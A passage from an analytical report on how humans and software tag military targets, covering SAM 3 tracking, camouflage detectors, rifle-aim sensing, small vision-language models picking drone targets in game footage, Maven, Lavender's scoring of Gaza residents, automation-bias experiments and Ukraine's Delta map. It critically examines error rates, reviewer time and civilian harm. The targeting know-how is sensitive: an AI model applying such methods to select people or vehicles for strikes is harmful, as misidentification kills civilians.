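Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), which announces a faster version of the program, also lists the weaknesses of SAM 3. SAM 3 does poorly with specialist terms such as "platelet" unless developers give it extra training, and it cannot handle a phrase like "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf" without help from a language model. It also has difficulty with scenes containing many similar objects, because it tracked each object without reference to the others. A military column combines all three problems. A person can easily click on the third truck from the front, but SAM 3 would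 have difficulty finding it from that phrase.

Carion and colleagues explain that training one network to both detect and track objects creates a conflict, because a detector should treat all trucks alike while a tracker has to tell them apart. They therefore built a detector for detection and classification and a separate tracker for association.

SAM 3 and SAM 2.1 were each given an object at the start of a clip and scored on how well they followed it. On DAVIS 2017, a long-established set of clips, SAM 3 scored 92.2 and SAM 2.1 scored 90.7. On MOSEv2, a much harder set, they scored 60.3 and 47.9. Following a marked object is close to solved in easy footage but still far from it in difficult footage, which matches the uneven record of target lock in Ukraine.

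To recover when objects hide one another, SAM 3 periodically replaces the tracker's outline with a new one from the detector, which limits drift. But the detector does not distinguish one truck from another, so the replacement can in principle move the track to the wrong truck.

All this takes far more computing power than a small drone carries. On a data-centre processor, SAM 3.1 tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and processes 32 frames per second, twice the earlier rate.

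### What happens without a hint

*IP-SAM* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested SAM 2 without a hint on pictures of camouflaged objects and measured the average error per pixel, where 0 is a perfect outline. On CHAMELEON, a set of 76 pictures, SAM 2 had an error of 0.182 with an empty prompt. In an automatic mode, where the program proposes many outlines and the testers keep the one it rates highest, the error rose to 0.500, about what a coin toss for every pixel would produce. The top-rated outline was often a clearly bounded piece of background, because the program gave camouflaged objects low confidence scores.

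That is a failure of a program designed to receive hints, not of machine vision in general. Zhang and colleagues added a small network that generates its own hints from the picture, and the system then beat detectors built specifically for camouflage. Some of those detectors already had errors of about 0.03 on CHAMELEON without any hints.

The specialised detectors do get another kind of hint, because every picture in these tests contains a camouflaged object. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, removed that guarantee by adding 1,000 scenes with no object and 2,000 with only uncamouflaged objects. Two leading detectors, CamoDiff and RUN, reported a camouflaged object in about 95% of the empty scenes and in all of the scenes with uncamouflaged objects. A third, USCNet, trained to separate conspicuous objects from camouflaged ones, reported one in 20%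 of the empty scenes and 78% of the others.

The false alarms in empty scenes are more serious because the detector has outlined leaves, whereas in a scene with an ordinary object it has found something real and misjudged only whether the object is camouflaged. For a weapon searching a large area of mostly empty ground, the rate of false alarms in empty scenes matters more than how accurately the detector outlines objects.

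Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues built a detector that first decides whether any object is present, and it produced significantly fewer false alarms. Carion and colleagues raised SAM 3's score for judging presence from 0.44 to 0.68 by training it on many phrases naming things that were not in the picture. The camouflage collections contain many insects and spiders, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a military detector would report tanks in an empty field. But it does show that a detector can do very well on a standard test without having learned to report that nothing is there.

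### A soldier's aim as an unspoken tag

Clicking takes attention that a soldier under fire may not be able to spare. Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*. Recognition software needs labelled pictures from real operations, and few exist, but asking soldiers to label pictures during a mission could distract them from critical tasks, with potentially catastrophic results. They propose "opportunistic sensing", or getting the labels from things soldiers already do.

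Tweedell's slides for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, describe a rifle fitted with a camera and motion sensors. Soldiers aimed at a still target, followed a moving one and switched between person-shaped silhouettes. The approach comes from research on eye movements, which distinguishes between a steady gaze, a smooth pursuit and a jump from one object to another. Software used only the motion data to sort the soldiers' behaviour into six categories: raising the weapon, aiming steadily, moving between targets, tracking, firing, and none of these.

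The software was right 95% of the time and could work in real time. The slides don't give the number of soldiers or the accuracy for each category. If the soldiers spent most of the session aiming steadily, the software could score well overall while often missing the rarer actions.

Tweedell describes two ways to use the result. The first is to use the soldier's aiming movements to steady the box that recognition software draws around a target. The box tends to flicker or vanish when the software loses the object for a few frames. If the soldier is aiming at something stationary, the system can use motion sensor readings of how the barrel has turned to keep the box at the same place in the surroundings. If the soldier is tracking a moving target, the target stays near the same place in the camera picture, so the system keeps the box there. The slides contain no figures for how much steadier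 the box became.

The other use is to label images for training. Frames recorded while a soldier aims at something are more likely to contain a target than frames recorded while the rifle points at the ground, so aiming data helps to identify useful footage. According to an abstract published by the defence information centre DSIAC, the laboratory collected such data in live-fire experiments and simulated battles between units, and extended the approach to vehicle fire controls.

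None of the six categories means "hostile". A soldier may raise a rifle to look at someone through its sight, to cover a doorway, or to follow a person while deciding whether they are a threat, and the barrel can move identically in each case. In the aiming experiment, everything the soldiers aimed at was a practice silhouette that the experimenters had set up as a target. On patrol, the same software would report "tracking" with the same confidence if a soldier's rifle followed a civilian.

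In a related experiment, Brunyé, McIntyre and colleagues (2024, *Movement Sensing Opportunities for Monitoring Dynamic Cognitive States*) tried to get more information from the rifle. They put 83 American soldiers in a virtual scene where a figure walked toward them. The soldiers had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was friend or enemy, then shoot it or let it pass. The researchers blended the two patterns to make some figures almost impossible to tell apart, and gave a mild electric shock for each wrong decision. After every decision, the soldiers rated how certain they were.

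The analysis covered 1,625 shots. In 581 of them (36%), the soldier was less certain than their own median. Software that analysed the rifle's path before each shot classified certainty correctly in 66% of cases, barely better than the 64% it would have achieved by labelling every shot "certain". The published error rates imply that the software caught only about one in five of the uncertain shots.

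Brunyé and colleagues found a statistical link between erratic rifle movement and doubt, and they regard the result as promising. But if a rifle's path is a poor indicator of whether the shooter was sure, it cannot be a dependable record of the shooter's judgment. Aim was also more informative in the laboratory than it is in the field. Soldiers in the experiment kept the rifle pointing down when they let a figure pass, so raising it nearly always meant they had decided to shoot.

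Aim is therefore useful evidence about where an object is, but poor evidence about what it is or whether anyone may attack it. This limitation does little harm when aim is used to steady a box around an object, as long as no one treats the box as identifying the object or permitting an attack. It matters more in training data, because a label that requires no attention from the soldier does not record a decision. If a soldier aims at a civilian, looks more closely and lowers the rifle, the recording may still enter the collection as a picture of a target unless someone reviews it.

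### Separating failures of seeing from failures of reasoning

Software may pick the wrong target because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but drew a bad conclusion. A human tag can help only with the first kind of error. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) introduces a way to tell the two apart.

The three researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game *Battlefield 6*, seen as if from an attack drone. A detector searched each clip for a "military tank" and passed on the frame with the highest-confidence detection. That frame then went to four vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. The models were two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and Gemma3, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

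In the first tests the models judged single vehicles. They were asked whether a detector was right to report an excavator or a lorry as a tank. Both Qwen models answered correctly in all 15 cases, Gemma3-12B in 14 and Gemma3-4B in 12. The Gemma models did worse at judging damage. Gemma3-12B recognised all 20 destroyed vehicles but also described 12 of the 20 intact ones as destroyed.

The researchers then built five scenarios, each containing a working tank, a truck and a wrecked tank. A model first acted as a scout and wrote a report on each picture. The same model, with its memory cleared, then acted as a commander that read the reports and sent a single drone to one of the three. The correct target was always the working tank. In a second round, called "controlled input", every commander received accurate reports written by Qwen3-VL-8B, so the other three models no longer depended on their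 own image recognition.

| Commander | Right choices with its own reports | Right choices with accurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Gemma3-12B had been reasoning from false reports. In one scenario, it described all three vehicles as destroyed and then chose among them anyway. When given accurate reports, it made no errors. Gemma3-4B kept failing even with accurate reports. In one case, it correctly repeated that the first objective was a working T-72 tank, then sent the drone elsewhere because of an overturned Abrams tank that appeared in none of the reports.

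Five scenarios is a very small sample. A model that is right 20% of the time would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts, so the improvement in Gemma3-12B is almost certainly real. A model that is right 40% of the time would get all five wrong about once in 13 attempts, so accurate reports may not have made Gemma3-4B worse, though they clearly did not correct its errors.

The reasoning was also easy. The commander's instructions described a working tank as the greatest threat and wrecks and trucks as less important, which nearly gave away the answer. The commander also declared every detected object hostile, and the model had to name one of the three objectives, with no option to hold fire. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can follow a short instruction, but not that it has tactical judgment, and the test did not measure whether a model could recognise a vehicle that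 nobody should attack.

Barkley and colleagues measured the benefit of accurate perception from any source. No person supplied the reports in their study, and a person's reports would sometimes be wrong.

The strong results of the Qwen models suggest that tagging may not always be necessary. With clear pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, could tell a working tank from a wreck without help. It took about 11 seconds per picture, long enough for a drone at 60 km/h to cover 180 metres, but faster chips will shorten that time.

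### Seeing remains the weak point of much larger models

Most of Gemma3-12B's perception errors disappear in the largest models, which run in data centres, but perception is still where those models go wrong most often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

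The 73% figure partly reflects the mix of questions, because 58% came with pictures and visual errors would have been common even if pictures were no harder than text. Even so, a question with a picture produced about twice as many wrong answers as one without. The two weakest models accounted for nearly a third of all failures, so the figure reflects their errors more than those of the leading models. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes of the failures, although a second model arrived at a similar figure of 72%. The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so the test is a poor guide to how often models misread pictures in general.

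Kelly and colleagues tested reliability by writing four versions of each question and measuring how often a model answered all four correctly four times in a row. The nine best models did this for 83% to 97% of text questions but only 64% to 89% of questions with pictures. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its reliability rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones. A model that has misread a picture mostly continues to reason from the misreading, as Gemma3-12B did on a smaller scale.

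Other tests support this finding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) posed 2,876 short visual questions that are easy for people and found consistent weaknesses across models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used puzzles that require looking over a picture repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. The best of six models solved 9 of 85 puzzles, while people averaged 96%. These results date from July, before the release of the models that now lead Kelly and colleagues' ranking, so the gap may have narrowed.

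Several of these errors resemble the problems of finding a target. In 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, an object was partly hidden or overlapped another. In 8% of wrong answers, the model responded to the familiar version of a question and ignored a changed detail. Targeting software with this fault might mistake an ambulance painted like an army truck for an army truck. Position was the largest single source of error, and a click supplies position directly. But Kelly and colleagues did not give the models clicks, so the number of errors a human hint would have removed is unknown.

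### What the laboratory leaves out

The most obvious omission from these tests is an enemy. The makers of *Battlefield 6* had no reason to disguise their tanks from a detector, and the pictures in a benchmark stay the same after a model has learned them. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, favours much wider military use of computer vision and calls the technology mature. Yet in *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that models trained on a fixed set of pictures may quickly become obsolete, because adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. An intelligence analyst can often manage with the label "tank", but an attack may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and developers struggle to obtain and update labelled pictures for such fine distinctions.

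SAM 3's task covers clips of up to 30 seconds, about as long as a drone needs to fly the last 500 metres to a locked target. The tracking results may therefore apply to a lock better than most laboratory findings do. They are of little use for judging a tag that has to last through a long flight or a night.

The test pictures are cleaner than many that pilots see. Barkley and colleagues deliberately used only clips in which the detector had already found something, so their experiment could not show how often the detector would miss a tank in smoke. A human hint probably helps more in bad footage, where software does worst, but the person tagging the target sees the same footage and may make more mistakes. Tests that take their hints from the correct labels cannot measure which effect is larger. Experiments in which people review a machine's suggestions come closer to measuring this, since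 those people can be wrong.

The experiments also begin after someone has decided who the enemy is. Barkley and colleagues specified the enemy in the instructions. Brunyé and colleagues defined the enemy by a camouflage pattern that the soldiers had learned beforehand, and even then the soldiers were often unsure. In combat, a person may have to judge hostility from behaviour, location or someone else's report, and a benchmark has no correct answer for that judgement.

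## Maven and Lavender: the machine proposes a target and a person approves it

Armies can also reverse the order, so that software tags possible targets and a person then checks the tags. The software learns from a large collection of pictures or personal records that people have already tagged, then applies similar tags to whatever its sensors and databases cover. The American system Maven tags vehicles, ships and buildings this way, and the Israeli system Lavender reportedly tagged people.

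### From labelled pictures to yellow boxes

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the scale with an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

People labelled at least 4 million images of military objects such as warships to train the software, according to the reference article *Project Maven*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the project labelled data, built networks and gathered users' reactions at the same time, in repeated rounds, so that soldiers' complaints could shape the next version. This speeds up improvement, but it can also spread mistakes, because a box that a hurried analyst wrongly approved becomes a training label if developers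 reuse it.

In December 2017 the team sent its first product to the Middle East, a program for analyzing video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Maven went from sorting video to proposing targets during exercises at an army base in North Carolina. One summer evening in 2020, a program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a trial later that year in which the algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open.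 This counted as a success in the exercise, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and the reviewer would have to catch the error if the system reported it as a tank.

Today a potential target in live satellite or drone video appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. According to CSIS's description of public demonstrations, the user selects a detected object, and the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels.

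People must do more than check a label before a strike. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes the other steps for British and NATO forces. Someone has to establish that the rules of engagement allow the attack and that the target is not on a restricted or no-strike list. Planners estimate the risk to civilians and try to reduce it, and a person with the right authority has to accept the remaining risk.

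### How often Maven is right

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024, as summarised by the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. Snow changes the background and hides tracks and edges, and a network trained mostly on other landscapes has seen few examples of it.

These figures are out of date. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no accuracy rate, either overall or for snow. The old figures also cover only real tanks. They don't count the lorries and sheds that the software labelled as tanks, and that number largely determines how much work is left to the reviewer.

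The percentages can still illustrate why the order of work matters. Suppose a set of pictures shows 100 tanks, of which soldiers would find 84 and Maven 60. If the soldiers look only at what Maven has flagged and recognise 84% of those 60 tanks, they confirm about 50. If they search all the pictures themselves and then add Maven's finds, the two together miss only about 6 tanks (0.16 × 0.40 × 100) and find about 94, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. The mistakes usually are related, because netting and haze make a tank hard for anyone to see, so the total found would be between 84 and 94.

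The combined search is clearly better, but it requires people to look at everything, which is the labour that Maven was meant to save.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than wars, and the count leaves out the people who labelled the pictures and maintain the software, but a hundredfold difference is too large for these caveats to explain. Much of the saving came from the tedious work of collecting data. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

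But fewer people also means less human attention per target. If a cell of 20 handled the 1,000 targets an hour in the Army Times headline, each person would receive one every 72 seconds, without breaks. If two people had to check each target, each person would have 36 seconds per target. Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 1,500 hours of work, or 188 people on eight-hour shifts.

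In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS considers this ten times what was possible before Maven existed. In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that all US combatant commands used Maven, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that its uses now included logistics and budgets. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users.

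A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer. Tollast and colleagues attribute the pace to data collected over decades, and planners may have spent days on a particular building long before the war. Such preparation suits fixed sites, but a mobile missile launcher has to be found during the campaign. Reviewers are therefore short of time mainly when targets are mobile, and these are also the easiest to confuse with civilian vehicles.

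Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns over time across thousands of detections. A reviewer can check a yellow box by looking at the picture, but a pattern drawn from thousands of boxes is much harder to check because the reviewer would have to examine many of the detections behind it.

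### How Lavender reportedly scored people

Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database preserves the investigation as *‘Lavender’* (2024). Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Fortune could not verify the officers’ accounts.

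According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Analysts first supplied records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics those people shared and searched for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a machine of this type without naming Lavender. Its examples of such characteristics include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

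People whose scores exceeded a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list reportedly held 37,000 names. The number depended on where officers set the threshold, and one said they lowered it on days when targets ran out.

Lowering the score threshold adds names that are wrong more often than the list's average error rate suggests. If the 20,000 highest-scoring names are 95% correct and the whole list of 37,000 is 90% correct, the 17,000 added names are only about 84% correct. An officer who knows only the average would underestimate the risk of error for those people.

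### How a loose label reaches people nobody labelled

A source who had worked with the data science team objected to the training data. The team had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants.

Such a mistake spreads because the software works from examples of militants rather than a definition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 example "operatives" are civil defence workers. They may call the same dispatchers, work at odd hours and move from one bombed site to another. If these habits are more common among the examples than in the general population, the software raises the score of anyone who shares them. A rescue worker or ambulance driver whom no analyst has looked at can then receive a high score. A wrong training label therefore affects everyone who resembles the example,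 unlike a wrong tag in a target database, which affects the person tagged.

The Lieber Institute also says of Gaza, in general terms, that results will be systematically flawed when the categories in training data are too broad or ambiguous. Systematic errors are worse than random ones here because they fall repeatedly on the same groups. The groups the officers listed were police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

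Testing may also fail to show that a label is too loose. Before the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. "Affiliated" is broader than belonging to its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

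Taken at face value, a 10% error rate on 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly listed. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The system is still accurate by the usual standards of classification. If Gaza had about 40,000 militants, the software wrongly listed only one in 600 of the other residents. It made thousands of errors because it scored more than two million people.

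### Twenty seconds per name

The officers said that for alleged junior militants, the only human check on identity was confirming that the person was male, since the armed groups had no women. One officer, whom the investigation calls B., reported spending 20 seconds on each name, often listening to a voice on a recording, and described this contribution as "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

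The total amounts of work are easy to calculate.

| Review per name | Work for 37,000 names | Time for 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Less than 1 day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 13 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 77 days |

Reviewing everyone for half an hour each would have taken a small team most of the first three months of the war, and a larger team could have finished sooner. B.'s account suggests that time was not the main constraint. B. handled dozens of names a day, and sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. A 12-hour shift would have allowed 12 minutes per name, though B. surely had other duties. Another officer gave a different reason, that junior militants did not justify investing the manpower and time.

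The content of the check matters more than its length, because checking that a target is male can't catch a wrongly listed man. B. described a common error in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A male voice on that phone would have passed the check, even though the speaker wasn't the militant.

According to the officers, once a man was approved as a target, the army usually bombed him at home at night, after automated tracking indicated that he had arrived. For a time, it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Even when the man had been correctly identified, the strike could miss him. On several occasions, the army bombed a house when he was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

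### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

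The two accounts conflict less about procedure than they seem to, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what people did. A rule can require an independent examination even when the people applying it spend only 20 seconds. An earlier IDF statement, quoted in another article in the AI Incident Database, acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

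The accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. The investigators obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. The lecturer said that intelligence staff had used it in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The footage is good evidence that such software existed, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed its output after October 2023.

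The 20-second figure is more doubtful. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting by the Washington Post and judge that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They add that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, but they do not examine the evidence. Yuval Abraham, the reporter who led the investigation, stood by the account in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* and maintained that for many months the only identity check was whether the target was a man. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

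Kahn and colleagues' explanation, even if correct, would shift responsibility without solving the problem. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain level of error, the decisive human judgment was the choice of threshold, made once for thousands of people.

### Experiments with aircraft and advice

B. said officers began with fuller checks but dropped them after the system proved right most of the time. This fits the automation conundrum Puscas described. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

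*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each in 7 or 10 seconds and with some features hidden. In some of these rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, described as well tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

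The main measure was how often people changed their answer. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge producing overconfidence. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

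Half of the advice was correct and some changes were improvements, so changing an answer is not the same as automation bias. Among people who had doubted their own ability, the accuracy of their changes rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their experience with AI increased. Experience seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad, which is more useful than just making them suspicious.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. As a share of only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The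 cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for untested ones, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% during practice compared with 52%. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for this, but the model can't adjust for everything that leads someone to West Point, or for the three years between the two surveys, when AI became far more familiar.

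The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people waste good suggestions. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice, and the study counts 1,592. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

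In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A person reviewing Maven's yellow boxes or Lavender's scored names sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. The cadets' 8% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often an officer would approve a wrong proposal, even before accounting for fatigue, fear and a commander who wants more targets.

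### When approval amounts to tagging

The case for treating approval as a form of tagging is that both end with a person accepting responsibility for one target. A person who confirms a tank in a yellow box has looked at an object, judged what it is and decided to make it a target. It matters little that software noticed the tank first, just as it would matter little if another soldier had pointed it out.

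That argument holds only if the person could have reached a different conclusion. DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. A reviewer needs evidence that could show the proposal to be wrong. A picture of a tank in the open is such evidence, and 20 seconds may be enough to review it. A reviewer can't check a score of 87 out of 100 by listening to a voice, and would need to examine the messages, contacts and locations behind the score and consider innocent explanations for them. The officers said nobody was required to look at that raw intelligence.

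Reviewers also have to know what the label means. "Hamas operative" might refer to a fighter, a former member or a civil defence worker, and not all of these people are lawful targets. Reviewers should know how often the system errs in the conditions they are working in, because an analyst who trusted Maven's boxes equally in desert and snow would have been badly misled in 2024. The cadets' response to the description of their adviser suggests that people can use such information if they get it.

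Time matters less than these requirements, because an hour spent reviewing the wrong evidence achieves little. But some checks take a long time, such as finding out who now carries a phone or whether a family has moved into a building. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, but reviewers must also be free to reject a proposal without being punished for slowing the work.

An army could measure whether its reviewers meet this standard. It could slip proposals that it knows to be wrong into the queue, with safeguards to prevent any strike on them, and record how many the reviewers reject. If p is the share of the machine's proposals that are right and c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and if they reject no correct ones, then

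share of approved targets that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p at 90%, reviewers who catch no errors leave the share of approved targets that are correct at 90%. Reviewers who catch half the errors raise it to 95%, and those who catch nine in ten raise it to 99%. On a list of 37,000 people, the number wrongly approved would fall from 3,700 to 1,850 and then to 370. A reviewer whose c is close to zero adds almost no information by approving a target.

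### Machines that catch human errors

Defenders of these systems reply that people make mistakes too, and that a machine's suggestions can reveal those mistakes. Software doesn't become tired and careless the way analysts do after labeling video for hours. B. expressed more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People can also override correct information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

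In the calculation with 100 tanks, soldiers who searched for themselves and then consulted Maven did better than soldiers or Maven alone. But this benefit depends on two judgments that are at least partly independent. An officer who only confirms that a listed person is male adds no second judgment about whether that person is a fighter. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but finds that the evidence from Gaza points to speed as the main purpose.

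Having the person tag the target first and the software then check for problems would preserve more of the benefit. The software could warn of problems such as a nearby entry on the no-strike list, a label that conflicts with another sensor, or a photograph that is three weeks old. Maven's interface can already display no-strike locations. A false warning causes a delay or a missed opportunity, while a false proposal that nobody catches can kill people who were never lawful targets. The same error rate would therefore usually do less harm in software that can only issue warnings. People might still come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance, an error of omission that neither of the aircraft experiments could measure.

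## Delta: one battlefield picture shared by people and machines

In Ukraine's Delta system, tags go onto a digital map that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or computer, so a crew can attack an object it never saw. When a pilot instead locks a target on live video, only that drone can use the mark. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Delta to volunteers who began building it in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas. The defence ministry took it over in 2023. By mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects to the map a month, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026).

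### What an entry holds

Each symbol on the map opens a record. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes what a record can contain. Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw parts of the system at work during a six-month assignment supporting Ukraine.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Use to a strike crew |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates | Where to search |
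| Type and side | A label such as "car" or "howitzer"; friendly, enemy or unknown | What to look for |
| Time | When someone observed the object | How far it may have moved |
| Evidence | An image or video | A way to check the label |
| Source | The name or handle of the person or crew that reported it | Someone to ask |
| History | Earlier observations and current status | Whether it has moved or someone has already hit it |

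The person making an entry classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, and neither Andreasen nor CSIS describes a numerical confidence score. The rule is sensible, but it forces an observer who is fairly sure of seeing a howitzer to choose between a precise label that may be wrong and a vague one that discards information. A later user who reads "howitzer" can't tell whether the observer was 60% or 95% sure without studying the picture or asking. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* recommends attaching confidence scores and machine-readable reasons to the suggestions made by software like Delta's.

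The handle on an entry identifies who published it, so a strike crew can ask that person by secure chat whether a vehicle is still moving. That person may have seen the vehicle, or may only have approved an object that software found.

### How people and software add entries

Many entries start with a person watching drone video. A module called Vezha carries the live streams, and operators place markers from them directly on the map. Illia Malko, a drone intelligence operator quoted in CEPA's *The Heart of War*, said this lets operators add targets "almost immediately". CSIS found that several operators can watch one stream and log what they see together.

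Avengers, the ministry's recognition software, examines video streams in the background. In the sequence Andreasen describes, it flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. A person looks at the picture, decides what the object is and publishes it to a layer of the map. Other crews and commanders with permission can see the object as an entry only after it is published.

Other machine reports reach Delta faster than a person could study them. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for low-flying drones and missiles, typically reports a threat's type, position and direction within 12 seconds. CSIS puts Zvook's false-positive rate at 1.6%. Radar crews often keep their sets off until such an alert arrives, because radar emissions attract Russian attacks. Another program, Griselda, extracts locations from intercepted Russian conversations and soldiers' group chats, which drone crews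 can then fly out to check. Both kinds of report start a search with a better sensor, so a mistake usually wastes a flight or exposes a radar instead of causing a strike.

### Twelve thousand detections a week

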